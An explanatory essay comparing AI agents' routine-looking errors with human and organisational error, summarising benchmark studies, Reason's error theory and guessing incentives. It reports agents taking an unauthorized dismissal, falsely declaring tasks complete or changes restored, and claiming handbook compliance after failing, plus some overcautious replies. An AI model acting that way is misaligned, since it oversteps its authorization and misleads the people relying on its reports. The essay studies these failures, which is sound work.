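Before GPT-5.5 carried out the unauthorized dismissal in HANDBOOK.md, it searched for written authorization and noted that there was none, so a reviewer can tell that it had this information. Some newer agents leave no such notes because they run on what developers call *System One models*, after the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast and deliberate thinking. Such a model receives a description of the situation and a list of possible actions, and gives each action a probability without writing any text. It typically answers in 27 to 225 milliseconds, compared with 2.3 seconds for a reasoning model. When it picks the wrong action, the log contains only the action and its probability.

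In *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) tested whether a model that acts wrongly has misread the situation or has read it correctly and still chosen badly. They asked the model for its next action and, separately, for facts about the same situation, such as whether the last action had worked. The model answered each question without seeing the other questions or its answers to them.

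### Four outcomes in one household task

Many of the situations come from ALFWorld, a text simulator of household chores. In an invented example in the simulator's style, an agent has to put a chilled apple on the dining table. It has taken an apple from the countertop, walked to the fridge and opened it. Its permitted actions include closing the fridge, going to the dining table and cooling the apple, which is the right choice. The factual questions cover where the agent is, what it is holding, whether its last action succeeded and whether it has cooled the apple.

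| Answers about the facts | Next action | What this does not prove |
|---|---|---|
| All right | Cool the apple | That the model understood everything relevant |
| All right | Go to the dining table | That the fault lies purely in choosing |
| "The apple is already cold" | Cool the apple | That the model used a shortcut |
| "The apple is already cold" | Go to the dining table | That the misreading caused the wrong action |

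The cautions in the last column come from Li and colleagues, who score the model as having the facts right only if it answers every factual question correctly.

### Why the share grows as errors fall

The researchers tested 17 fast systems on 19,663 situations, mostly from three simulators and from airline and retail customer service. Fourteen were System One models, and three were ordinary language models whose probabilities the team read directly. OpenAI's reasoning model GPT-6.1 Sol served as a reference. When the six most accurate systems, including GPT-6.1 Sol, chose a wrong action, they had every measured fact right 73–85% of the time.

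The middle three columns below are shares of all situations.

| System | Wrong actions | Every fact right | A fact wrong | Share of wrong actions with every fact right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kev-9B | 37.4% | 18.4% | 19.0% | 49% |
| JEV | 23.7% | 17.3% | 6.4% | 73% |
| Eikos-27B | 20.5% | 15.9% | 4.6% | 78% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 18.9% | 15.3% | 3.6% | 81% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 11.6% | 9.9% | 1.7% | 85% |

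Better systems take fewer wrong actions, but the decline is much steeper for those that involve a misread fact. From Kev-9B to GPT-6.1, these fall by a factor of eleven, while wrong actions taken with every fact right fall by a little under half and so make up a larger share of the errors that remain.

The high share of wrong actions that came with every fact right is also partly expected, because these systems rarely misread anything. JEV, a commercial System One model, answered every factual question correctly in 83% of the situations. If misreading had no connection with its actions, 83% of its wrong actions would have come with every fact right, but the actual figure is lower. JEV chose wrongly more often in situations it misread (38%) than in those it read correctly (about 21%), but it misread relatively few.

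Choosing the right action isn't good evidence that an agent read the situation correctly. In 300 coding situations, JEV and Gemma-4-31B chose the right next step every time, but JEV answered only 85% of the factual questions correctly.

In the simulators, an action counts as correct only if it begins a shortest plan based on what the agent has seen, so some actions counted as wrong did no harm. Li and colleagues used the simulator's full information to calculate how much harm each wrong choice actually did. Depending on the system and the simulator, between 5% and 42% of the "wrong" actions were as good as the correct ones. For GPT-6.1's errors after correct reading, the figure was 34% in the household simulator and 96% in text-based cooking games, so its 85% includes many harmless actions. Most errors in the household simulator added at most one step. In the cooking games, 6% of the fast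 systems' errors after correct reading made the goal unreachable, compared with 20% after a misreading.

GPT-6.1 also lost points for caution. In customer service, it often replied to the customer, or sometimes looked up the record again, when the answer key called for an action, typically a change the customer had just confirmed. These two behaviors account for 80% of its errors there. Whether they would matter to a company depends on the change.

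### The 141 situations that defeated 14 systems

Fourteen of the fast systems chose correctly more than half the time and could process enough of the questions to compare. All 14 got every fact right but chose wrongly in the same 141 situations. If each system's failures of this kind had fallen at random among situations of similar difficulty, the expected number of situations shared by all 14 would have been zero. More than half of all such failures occurred in situations where at least seven systems failed this way, compared with 16% expected by chance. GPT-6.1 chose correctly in 40% of the 141 situations, compared with 88% overall.

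The 14 systems are less independent than they look. Seven are, or derive from, the open model Qwen3.8-27B, two come from its smaller relative Qwen3.5-9B, and three come from Google's Gemma 4. The other two, JEV and OpenAI Decisions, are commercial services. Shared ancestry probably explains part of the overlap, which matters to anyone who plans to use one of these systems to check another. An overly strict answer key would also produce shared failures, because every competent system might choose the same good action that the key leaves out. Both explanations could be true, and these situations may also simply be harder.

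### Whether the questions cover what the decision needs

A wrong action after correct answers suggests a bad decision only if the answers contain enough information to choose the right action. Suppose the household agent had to answer only three questions: where it is, what it is holding and whether its last action succeeded. An agent that has just opened the fridge and one that has just cooled the apple would both be standing at the fridge, holding an apple, after a successful action. The first should cool the apple next, and the second should go to the table. A model could answer all three questions correctly and still not know whether the apple has been cooled.

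Li and colleagues turned this into a test that doesn't involve a model. Take a group $S$ of situations with the same goal, the same rules and the same correct answers to the factual questions, and let $G(s)$ be the set of acceptable actions in situation $s$. The questions suffice for that group if

$$\bigcap_{s \in S} G(s) \neq \emptyset,$$

which means that at least one action is acceptable in all of them. Checking the situations two at a time is not enough. If three situations accept the actions {a, b}, {b, c} and {a, c}, every pair has an action in common, but no action suits all three.

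In the real benchmarks, the questions often miss facts that the decision depends on, so the headline shares mix these omissions with bad decisions. The team therefore generated 1,200 situations in which the questions provably cover every fact needed. Each has four rules in order of priority, a default action, and a history that establishes eight facts, four relevant to the rules and four distractors.

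For example, a store's refund policy might give store credit for gifts under its first rule and refund anything bought in the past month under its second. A customer returns a gift bought last week. The return meets the conditions of both rules, but the first has priority, so the agent should give store credit. A refund would be wrong, even though the gift was bought within the past month and the second rule refunds such purchases.

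JEV answered questions about the relevant facts almost perfectly, and it always chose the correct action when given a list of the eight facts instead of the history. Given only the history, it chose correctly 79.1% of the time. Of its 251 errors, 125 applied a later rule whose condition was also true, 103 acted on a true but irrelevant fact, and 23 took the default action when a rule applied. It never applied a rule whose condition was false. A reviewer who checked the history would therefore find an apparent reason for most of the wrong actions.

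The researchers then gave each model its own earlier answers along with the history. In a further test, ordinary code, rather than the models, applied the rules to those answers.

| System | History only | History plus own answers | Code applies the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEV | 79.1% | 96.8% | 99.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 79.7% | 95.5% | 98.7% |
| Clef-27B | 59.3% | 74.7% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56.4% | 76.7% | 96.5% |

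Clef is the clearest example, because its answers were right in nearly every situation, yet it chose wrongly a quarter of the time even when it had those answers. Irrelevant facts caused most of the wrong choices, and removing those facts raised its accuracy by 33 points. Not every model showed this pattern. Gemma-4-31B chose correctly 99.1% of the time from the history alone, and most of GPT-6.1's 86 errors here came from misreading.

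### Household tasks without a rule to apply

Code could correct these decisions because the rules were explicit, but few household tasks come with a list of rules. Even supplying the correct answers to the factual questions improved most systems' accuracy by only 1 to 7 points on a sample of 2,783 situations from the original benchmark.

On 644 household situations, JEV gained 5 points when given the facts a planner would need, but 16 points when given the next sub-goal, such as "fetch the object" or "go to the appliance". When asked to name the sub-goal, it was right only two-thirds of the time. In 37% of its errors, it correctly answered separate questions about every fact and the sub-goal but chose an action that didn't follow from those answers.

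Correct information sometimes reduced accuracy. When the agent had seen one of the two objects it needed but not the other, adding the planner's facts, which included a list of places not yet searched, cut Gemma's accuracy from 65.9% to 34.1%. Gemma tended to go searching when it should have fetched the object it had already found.

All of this evidence is about behaviour and doesn't reveal the computation inside the model. A model that correctly reports holding an apple may not have used that fact when it chose an action. Li and colleagues also tested single decisions on recorded histories, so their error rates don't show how often a running agent would notice a mistake and recover.

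### Edited customer records

The team edited one field in a customer's record so that the company's policy required a different action. Most of the systems they compared answered every question about the edited situations correctly. Yet in 83 matched cases, Clef changed its action only 22% of the time, Qwen3.8-27B 57%, and Eikos-27B, the best, 72%.

The systems did much better when the researchers changed a rule and stated the change. In cooking games with unusual rules, the stronger systems followed the stated rules in 90–99% of situations. Perhaps a stated rule points fairly directly to the action, while a changed field matters only after the model combines it with a policy. That would fit the refund example, but the difference could also come from the two tests using different tasks.

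### Confidence in the chosen action

Expected calibration error ranged from 2.6% for Cygnet to 26.6% for Vega-27B, excluding two systems that rarely chose correctly. This measure doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. Vega-27B was far too cautious, with an average confidence of 51% and an accuracy of 78%. Gemma-4-31B, the most accurate fast system, was overconfident, with an average confidence of 98% and an accuracy of 79%. Its calibration error was smaller, at 19.1%, but it is the worse of the two for a company that sends cases to a person when confidence is low.

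JEV's confidence was more useful. On the generated situations, Li and colleagues asked it again, with its own answers added, whenever its confidence was below 70%. Asking again in these cases, which made up 38% of the situations, raised overall accuracy from 79.1% to 93.2%, close to the 96.8% from asking again every time.

### Word's steps in OneNote

Two other studies tested language-model agents on ordinary computer work. *Are We There Yet?* (Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) gave eight blind people an agent they could operate with a screen reader, which reads a program's contents aloud. Over three weeks, the participants issued 1,258 commands in 12 Windows applications. GPT-5 ran the agent during the study, and the researchers later repeated every command with four other models. GPT-5 did best, fully completing 52.5% of the commands.

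In 102 of its 597 unsuccessful attempts (17.1%), GPT-5 relied on a procedure it had learned instead of working from the controls on the screen. Commands that worked in Word sometimes failed in OneNote because the model followed Word's steps there. The same problem occurred in Word when the model was asked to insert a comment. It went to the Review tab, as Microsoft's instructions advise, although the option was under Home.

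The five models made the error of relying on learned procedures in 335 of 3,489 unsuccessful attempts (9.6%). GPT-5, the most successful model, made this error roughly twice as often as the other four, whose combined rate was about 8%. This may be because GPT-5 knows more procedures, but it also worked on participants' own computers, while the others started from fresh copies of the applications. The unsuccessful attempts include those that completed part of the task, and one attempt could have several faults.

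In a related error, agents chose a common option instead of the one the user had specified. This occurred in 11.4% of GPT-5's unsuccessful attempts. When asked for custom margins, for example, agents sometimes picked "Normal" or "Narrow". A sighted user might notice this at a glance, but a blind user would have to check the setting or trust the agent.

The agents received a screenshot and a structured list of the controls, so they had the information they needed. But because Kodandaram and colleagues did not ask the agents separate factual questions, their study can't show whether GPT-5 overlooked OneNote's controls or identified them correctly and followed Word's procedure anyway.

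### When a working strategy stops working

Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, tested agents that work by typing commands into a computer terminal. Their automated method takes a successful run and finds a condition it relied on that the instructions never promised, such as permission to write to a folder. It then changes only that condition, without telling the agent, and keeps the task and grading the same. A changed case enters the benchmark only if the old solution fails, an adapted one works, and GPT-5.5 solves it at least once in eight attempts. This produced 345 pairs of control and trap cases from three benchmarks.

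The table gives success rates on 140 of the pairs.

| Model | Original task | Changed task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 74.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5% | 61.9% |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7% | 74.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4% | 74.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6% | 29.4% |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9% | 35.5% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5% | 23.6% |

Average success also fell on the other two benchmarks, from 63.6% to 37.6% and from 56.2% to 39.8%. Some drop was almost certain because the researchers kept only changes that make a known solution fail, so the changed tasks are a poor guide to how often agents fail in everyday use. Comparing models is more informative. GPT-5.4-mini beat DeepSeek-V4-Flash by 5 points on the original tasks but trailed it by 12 on the changed ones, which shows that an agent can score well in a familiar setting and still adapt poorly to changes.

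Several failed runs ended with an ordinary-looking result. One task was to count the log file lines that contained each of three words, including ERROR. The changed version of the task stored the same text in a different encoding, so a normal search found nothing. GPT-5.5 noticed that the zeros were suspicious, repeated the search, and reported zero for all three words. The correct counts were 4, 3 and 8. In another run, the model built a web service, confirmed that the file existed and declared the task complete without starting the service, which would have crashed.

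A run by Kimi-2.6 comes closest to the outcome Li and colleagues describe, in which an agent gets the facts right but takes the wrong action. The agent had to restore an updated biography to a website. Git, a program that tracks versions of files, automatically reapplied an earlier decision to keep the old text and marked the conflict between the two versions as resolved. Kimi read the file and recognized that it contained the old biography, but still saved it and reported that it had restored the changes.

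Singh and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label each step of the runs. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 each recognized that something was wrong in about 80% of their runs, but GPT-5.5 successfully changed its approach in 77.5% of runs and Grok in 47.1%. Grok repeated a failed approach at least once in 41% of runs, compared with 10% for GPT-5.5. Small differences mean little because GPT-5.5 was also one of the models being tested, but the differences in changing approach and repeating failed ones are large.

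When the instructions disclosed the change, the models recovered 59% to 82% of the success they had lost. More reasoning also helped some of them. GPT-5.4-mini solved 41.5% of the changed tasks at low reasoning effort and 61.9% at high effort, while Kimi did best at medium effort.

Training on ordinary tasks mostly strengthened the familiar strategies. It raised the score of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, from 36.3% to 56.9% on original tasks, but only from 7.1% to 11.1% on changed ones. Replacing half of the training tasks with changed versions of the other half raised its score on changed tasks to 29.5%. Also training the model to label the purpose of each action, such as diagnosing or verifying, raised that score to 37.9%.

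The team then added a reward for recovering from failed commands and for checking the result. The share of runs with a check after the last change rose from 49% to 87%, but success on the changed tasks barely moved, from 37.9% to 38.0%. A check in one of these logs was therefore weak evidence that the agent had solved the problem.

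## Why familiar responses win in machines and organisations

Most of the wrong actions in these cases were responses that had usually been right. Relying on such responses is not a fault in itself. A doctor who scanned every patient with chest pain for a clot would keep the scanner busy and delay the patients who needed it. Whether the familiar response is a mistake depends on how often exceptions occur, how well the available evidence distinguishes them, and how much harm each kind of error does.

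### A reasonable belief and a wrong action

Suppose that 950 of every 1,000 situations are routine and the other 50 are exceptions, in which the policy should stop. A warning cue appears in 10% of the routine situations and 40% of the exceptions, so it is four times as likely in an exception. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a situation with the cue is an exception:

$$P(\text{exception}\mid\text{cue}) = \frac{0.05 \times 0.40}{0.05 \times 0.40 + 0.95 \times 0.10} \approx 0.174$$

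The cue raises the probability that the situation is not routine from 5% to about 17%. The situation is still probably routine, and a policy that assigns an 83% probability to this is correct.

The right action also depends on how bad each error is. If a missed exception carries a loss of 10 and a needless stop a loss of 1, the expected loss after the cue is 0.174 × 10 = 1.74 for carrying on and 0.826 × 1 = 0.83 for stopping. The policy should therefore stop, even though about five in six of these stops will be unnecessary.

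| Rule | Exceptions missed | Needless stops | Decisions right | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always carry on | 50 | 0 | 95.0% | 500 |
| Stop at the cue | 30 | 95 | 87.5% | 395 |

Over all 1,000 situations, stopping at the cue reduces the total loss by about a fifth but leads to more wrong decisions. A developer who chose between the two rules by accuracy would therefore keep the familiar response.

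The example fits the robotaxis well. A short wait beside a school bus or after a collision does little harm, so even a modest chance that children are crossing or that someone is under the car justifies it. At Three Mile Island, the crew also misjudged the consequences of their choices. Their training had taught them to fear an overfull system, so leaving the injection pumps on seemed the more harmful choice.

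Several weak cues together can outweigh a low starting probability. If each cue is four times as likely in an exception as in a routine case, and the cues are otherwise unrelated, the probability of an exception rises from 17% after one cue to 46% after two and 77% after three. The operators had at least three signs of a leak, but they explained the hot pipe and the water in the sump separately.

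The rarity of exceptions doesn't justify an error when the input settles the question. The altered riddle about three rooms includes the fact that one of them is empty, and the HR handbook lists the only two people who can authorize a dismissal. Given facts like these, the case is almost certainly an exception, however rare exceptions are. Something other than rarity must explain why a policy gives the decisive fact too little weight or none.

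### James Reason's account of human error

Reason, the psychologist who wrote about latent errors, proposed an explanation for why familiar responses win in people. In *Decision Making in the Real World*, a lecture for aviators, he lists three ways the mind searches for a response. *Similarity matching* finds stored patterns that resemble the situation. *Frequency gambling* favours the pattern that has come up most often. Conscious inference works out the answer, but it is slow and can handle only a little at a time.

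When people have too little evidence or attention to settle a choice, they fall back on a frequent and familiar response. James Reason asked his audience who had said that the lamps were going out all over Europe, and predicted that most would think of Winston Churchill. The speaker was Sir Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary in 1914, but Churchill also fits the remark and is far better known.

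In *Human Error* (1990), Reason calls the resulting mistakes "strong-but-wrong". A rule gains strength each time it works, so a strong rule that matches the situation only partly can beat a weaker rule that matches it fully. A nurse might know one response that fits seven of a patient's ten symptoms and has worked 900 times, and another that fits all ten but has worked only twice. The first will often come to mind before the nurse has considered the other three symptoms.

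*The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, a chapter of Reason's later book *The Human Contribution*, shows that recent repetition can have a similar effect. A child answers a series of questions with "oak", "croak", "joke", "cloak" and "smoke", and is then asked to name the white of an egg. Nearly everyone says "yolk". The rhyme contributes, and so does the lack of a strong competing answer, because "albumin" is a rare word and people don't expect the question to contain the answer "white". Luchins's water-jar puzzles built up a habit in a similar way.

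Habit can also change what people perceive. The chapter describes train drivers who sometimes see a red signal as green because it has always been green at that point on the line. Reason's account therefore covers both misreading a situation and reading it correctly but choosing badly. It doesn't predict which of these errors will happen, and Li and colleagues tried to measure that in software agents.

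In a laboratory experiment, *Characterizing the behavioural correlates of error awareness* tested people on two rules, the second of which applied only if the first did not. In 76% of the errors on problems that called for the first rule, participants had correctly applied the second. Each rule was right half the time over the whole experiment, so a rule doesn't need to be the more common one to be applied wrongly. The commercial model JEV made the same kind of error when it applied a lower-priority rule whose condition was true.

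Reason intended his theory to be precise enough to implement on a computer. *A design for a fallible machine*, a chapter of *Human Error*, sketches an information-handling device that would usually work correctly but occasionally make the mistakes typical of people. His account describes many of the later machine errors well, including the repeated diagnosis of a collapsed lung and the use of Word's steps in OneNote. This similarity in behaviour does not show that a language model searches its memory as a person does.

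Slow reasoning may not correct a fast mistake, although the account also seems to imply that it will. KataGo's search, a rough counterpart of slow reasoning, often failed to help because the network that misevaluated the ring also determined which moves the search examined. GPT-5.5 likewise had time to look for the missing authorization but still processed the dismissal.

Reason also distinguishes misapplying a good rule from applying a bad one. The rule that a Go player can ignore a safe group is good, and fails only when the player applies it to a group that isn't safe. The manufacturer taught operators to cut injection when the pressurizer level was high, which was closer to a bad rule because it made no exception for a leak at the top of the tank. Even an attentive operator who followed it exactly would have been wrong during such a leak.

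### Rules that training examples cannot tell apart

A machine learns a policy by adjusting it to fit examples, and different rules can fit the same examples. The lamp shop's program could learn "replace a broken lamp" or "replace a broken lamp, and send a warning if it is dangerous". If only three of 10,000 training messages describe a danger, the first rule gets 99.97% of them right, and the second can improve on that by at most 0.03 percentage points. If the staff forgot to send a warning in those three cases, nothing in the examples favours the second rule.

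*Shortcut learning* occurs when a system learns a rule that works on its training examples but fails when the cue it uses doesn't indicate the right answer. A common example is an image classifier that recognizes cows partly by the grass around them and misses a cow on a beach. Grass is a reasonable cue, since it appears in most photographs of cows.

Relying on a shortcut is different from correctly estimating that exceptions are rare. In the 1,000-situation example, the policy gave exceptions a sensible probability, so a stronger cue would have changed its decision. A policy with a shortcut may not respond to the cue, however strong it is. Shortcuts are therefore a better explanation for the models' errors on the riddles, where they often ignored the altered detail even though it was decisive.

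Go provides the most detailed evidence. If Wu's explanation is right, KataGo counts liberties with a shortcut that rarely hurts its play in ordinary games, and adding ring positions to its training replaced that narrow rule with only a somewhat wider one.

Shortcuts explain the results of the refund-style tests of software agents less well. Clef almost always answered questions about the relevant facts correctly, so it had not simply learned to ignore them. If it used a shortcut, the shortcut must have come between identifying the facts and choosing the action.

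Like learned policies, people take shortcuts. The engineers who classified impacts on the Cruise car as front, rear, left or right chose categories that were adequate for the collisions they had in mind.

### Tests that reward a guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that language models guess because their tests reward guessing. On a test that gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", abstaining can never raise the expected score. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 four-option questions correctly and can only guess at the other 40. If it abstains on those 40, it scores 60. If it guesses, it gets about ten more right and scores about 70, despite giving about 30 wrong answers.

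Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its scale may still rank "I don't know" below a fairly good answer that contains invented facts.

They propose giving the model a confidence threshold $t$ and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for each wrong answer. Answering then raises the expected score only if the model's chance of being right is above $t$. At a threshold of 75%, the formula gives a penalty of 3 points, although the paper lists it as 2. With a 3-point penalty, the guesser in the example scores 60 + 10 − 90 = −20, while the model that abstains still scores 60.

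The same calculation applies to the earlier example of stopping at a cue. A wrong default was ten times as bad as a needless stop, so the threshold was 10/11, or about 91%. The policy assigned a probability of only 83% to the situation being routine, so it should have stopped. A model trained on tests without a penalty for wrong answers learns to act as if the threshold were zero.

Human raters may add to the problem. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), people who rate answers for training often prefer confident, fluent ones, so the models learn to sound confident. This might explain why agents in the office benchmark ended failed tasks by reporting that they had followed the handbook, but nobody has tested that explanation on those agents. They could also have learned this from workplace reports written by people, which tend to claim compliance too.

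The guessing theory fits models that recognize an ambiguous question when asked about it but otherwise answer without mentioning the ambiguity, and it fits their failure to ask for a missing detail. It explains less well why uncertainty scores were so low on questions with a missing detail, because a model that was guessing despite being unsure should have scored higher. Kalai and colleagues do cite evidence that training can distort confidence. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning, which rewards preferred answers, and less so afterwards.

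The theory explains little outside language models. KataGo learned from wins and losses in Go, where a player can't answer "I don't know", and the Waymo car in Austin did request help. Three Mile Island is a closer parallel. Candidates failed the manufacturer's certification exam if they let the pressurizer fill up, so they were penalized for the action that would have saved the core.

Kalai and colleagues point out that people, unlike models, also learn the value of admitting doubt outside school. The operators had much less chance to learn this, because the leak that made the rule dangerous was rare. Their exam was probably the main place they were graded on handling injection.

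### Familiar answers in organisations

Levitt and March (1988), in *Organizational Learning*, describe a *competency trap*. An organisation gets good results from an inferior procedure, uses it more, and becomes so skilled at it that it never practises a better procedure enough to benefit from it. For example, a repair shop's old method might fix 70 machines a week, while a new one would fix 50 in the first week but 90 a week after two months of practice. A manager who compares the first week's results will keep the old method, and every further week of practice with it makes it harder to replace.

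The trap describes the terminal agents quite well, since their training made familiar strategies stronger. It fits Babcock & Wilcox, the manufacturer of the two reactors, less exactly. The company's staff delayed Dunn's injection rule because they feared it would overfill the system, not because they had tried it and found it disappointing. But they had years of experience with the old rule and none with the new one, which probably made them take the fear more seriously than they should have.

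*A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice* (Cohen, March and Olsen, 1972) describes organisations with unclear goals, poorly understood methods and members who come and go. Problems, solutions, people and occasions for a decision arrive more or less independently, and what gets decided depends on which of them happen to come together at the time. A committee may settle a question before anyone has raised the real problem, or a problem may end up at another meeting. People also bring favourite solutions and look for problems to apply them to.

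Dunn's warning drifted between departments in this way, and no meeting or deadline forced anyone to decide. The model explains the delay but not why the objections all pointed the same way. If chance encounters alone had determined the response, one of the people who handled the memos might have argued for the new rule.

### Overload that feeds itself

Wrong decisions can also create more work for the people who made them. *Inducing and Mitigating a Self-Reinforcing Degradation in Decision-making Teams* (Hubbard, Kott and Martin, 2016) models a headquarters that sends orders to people in the field. Each wrong order causes problems that lead to more requests for decisions. With more to decide, the headquarters hurries and gets a larger share of its decisions wrong.

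Let $u$ be the number of new orders arriving from above at each step, $x_1$ the number of decisions that the headquarters handles, and $x_2$ the number of requests from the field. The model is

$$x_1(k+1) = x_2(k) + u(k), \qquad x_2(k+1) = K\,f(x_1(k))\,x_1(k),$$

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(x-a)/b}}.$$

Here $f$ is the share of wrong decisions. It reaches one half at a workload of $a$ and rises more gradually when $b$ is larger. $K$ is the number of new requests each wrong order produces.

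With $a = 100$, $b = 10$ and $K = 2$, a small increase in work has a very large effect. In the table, one round consists of orders going out to the field and requests coming back.

| Round | Workload with 60 new orders | Wrong | Workload with 70 new orders | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 1.8% | 70 | 4.7% |
| 2 | 62 | 2.2% | 77 | 8.8% |
| 3 | 63 | 2.4% | 84 | 16% |
| 4 | 63 | 2.4% | 97 | 42% |
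| 5 | 63 | 2.4% | 152 | 99% |

The workload settles at 60 new orders, but at 70 it keeps growing, and within five rounds nearly every decision is wrong. The threshold is about 64, so a manager who saw 2% errors at 60 would have little warning. If each wrong order produced less than one new request, the workload could not keep growing like this, although a heavy load could still cause many errors.

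These numbers are invented, and Hubbard and colleagues intend the model only to suggest possible patterns. They also note that most experiments showing that people become less accurate when they hurry involve simple tasks, and that there is little evidence about teams.

The loop resembles part of what happened at Three Mile Island. Cutting injection let the coolant boil, which made the pumps vibrate and caused other new problems for the crew. But most of the alarms came from the original upset. The loop isn't needed to explain Waymo's backlog during the San Francisco power cut, because the dark traffic lights produced plenty of requests without any wrong answers.

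Many routine-looking errors would break the loop because nobody sends them back. An unauthorized dismissal, a false diagnosis or a drive past a school bus may create no extra work for the decision-maker that day, in which case $K$ in the model is close to zero. The organisation stays calm and its error share stays the same, but it receives no signal that its orders are wrong.

### Machines, bureaucracies and markets

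Danzig (2022), in *Machines, Bureaucracies, and Markets as Artificial Intelligences*, argues that these three systems share a weakness. Each turns a complicated world into standard inputs: data for machines, entries on forms for bureaucracies, and prices for markets. Each then finds patterns in those inputs without understanding the context they came from. Danzig concludes that the brittleness and lack of common sense seen in machines are already familiar from institutions that people have used for centuries.

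The argument applies to the Cruise car, whose software reduced a collision to a type of object, a side of the car and a level of severity. It also applies to the control room, where operators judged the amount of water in the core from one gauge. Waymo's question in Austin reduced a street scene to a yes or no, and the person who answered it got it wrong.

However, the procedures introduced after Three Mile Island also reduce the plant to a few measurements, and they are an improvement. Standard inputs do harm when they omit what the decision depends on, but a richer description doesn't necessarily help. The office agents had the whole handbook, the emails and the profiles, but some still acted on the wrong detail.

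Danzig wrote before language models came into wide use, and his typical machine was an earlier kind of deep learning. A language model can read the nursery's entire letter, so its input is much less standardized than a form. Its choice of actions may still be narrow. If the shop's program can only replace, refund or call a human, it has to respond to the letter's warning about eleven other lamps with one of those three actions. None of the cases involves a market, so they don't test that part of the comparison.

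### Copies and colleagues

One objection to comparing machines with organisations is that a machine can run as thousands of identical copies. Suppose three reviewers each miss 10% of errors. If their misses are independent, all three will miss an error 0.1% of the time. If they are copies of one model with the same input, all three will miss it about 10% of the time. Waymo's fleet had this problem because every affected car had the same fault.

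Different models can also fail on the same inputs. In the tests by Li and colleagues, fourteen systems failed in the same 141 situations, though many of the systems were related. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research suggesting that models' errors become more alike as the models grow larger and more capable.

Different people's errors are not fully independent. *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error* uses the term *error traps* for situations that keep producing the same error in different people. In British studies of trains that passed red signals, a relatively small number of signals accounted for a very large proportion of the events, which suggested that the problem was more often hard-to-see signals than careless drivers. The crews at Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island had never worked together, but they had learned the same rule and made the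 same mistake.

Unlike identical copies, organisations have people with different knowledge and different reasons to speak up. Kelly and Dunn recognised the danger at Babcock & Wilcox, and a contractor's photograph of the road helped reveal how far the Cruise car had dragged the pedestrian. But dissent has to reach someone who can act on it, and Dunn's did not. Liability gives a company a reason to prevent harm, but after an accident it may also give people a reason to say little, as Derivan suspects happened after Three Mile Island.

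Waites (2026) argues in *Artificial Organisations* that human institutions separate duties and have one person check another's work, and have never relied on individuals being reliable. He applied this to a group of AI agents in which one wrote documents, another checked them against the sources, and a third judged the argument without seeing the sources. The checking agent classified 52% of the reviewed drafts as fabricated. All the agents came from one model family, so related models can evidently disagree when they have different tasks and information.

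That is only modest support for the idea. Waites made these observations without a controlled comparison, and the system drafted the paper about itself under his direction. The count of fabrications that the checker found also leaves out any that it shared with the writer and therefore missed.

Liability applies to machines indirectly, through the companies that build and run them. A robotaxi citation, for example, cost Waymo money, took up its attention, and contributed to the pressure for a repair.

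### Systematic and scattered errors

Schneier and Sanders argue that human mistakes cluster at the edges of a person's knowledge and often come with an admission of ignorance, while a language model's mistakes are scattered and strange. In their example, a model might be as likely to suggest that cabbages eat goats as to get a calculus question wrong.

Unlike the machine errors Schneier and Sanders describe, most errors in this field cluster around familiar patterns, and a person can usually see where the wrong answer came from. Go programs fail on rings of stones, and language models answer altered riddles as if the trick were still there. Human mistakes don't always come with doubt, either. Reason's rule-based mistakes happen when people think they know what they are doing, so Schneier and Sanders's contrast between human and machine mistakes fits someone struggling with calculus better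 than a trained reactor operator.

Their view is partly compatible with this. They mention that a model asked about an obscure place may name a well-known one, such as America, and suggest that this resembles the human habit of giving the first answer that comes to mind. Losing a ring of stones in Go may also have a familiar cause, even though it looks bizarre to a Go player because a beginner could have saved the ring.

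Hägele and colleagues measured the consistency of errors directly. They asked models the same questions at least 30 times and divided the error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}, \qquad \text{incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}}$$

Bias is the distance between the average answer and the correct one, and variance is the spread of the answers around their average. If the correct number is 100 and a model always answers 90, the error is all bias, so the incoherence is 0. If it answers 80 half the time and 120 the other half, its average is correct and the error is all variance, so the incoherence is 1. The study used a version of this calculation for probabilities on multiple-choice questions, and other versions gave similar results.

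The errors of Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models became more incoherent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This was partly because harder questions lead to longer reasoning. But even on the same question, the longer half of the responses was more incoherent than the shorter half, with similar accuracy. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent on easy questions and tended, though noisily, to be less consistent on the hardest ones. Hägele and colleagues expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

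In a small survey within the study, participants also judged the more intelligent people, animals, AI models and organisations to be less coherent. The survey measured impressions, and a large organisation may seem incoherent only because outsiders see more of its disagreements.

As with calibration, a high average incoherence can hide a group of systematic errors. If a model's errors are all variance on 90 questions, with one unit of error each, and all bias on 10 trap questions, with three units each, its overall incoherence is 90/(90 + 30) = 75%. Yet on each trap question, the model gives the same wrong answer every time.

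Hägele and colleagues associate consistent errors with the pursuit of a wrong objective. But a model that repeatedly diagnoses a collapsed lung, or looks for OneNote's controls where they would be in Word, is consistently wrong while pursuing the assigned task. Its errors count as bias, but they don't imply a wrong goal. Showing that goal-directed misbehaviour is rare would therefore not show that routine-looking errors are rare.

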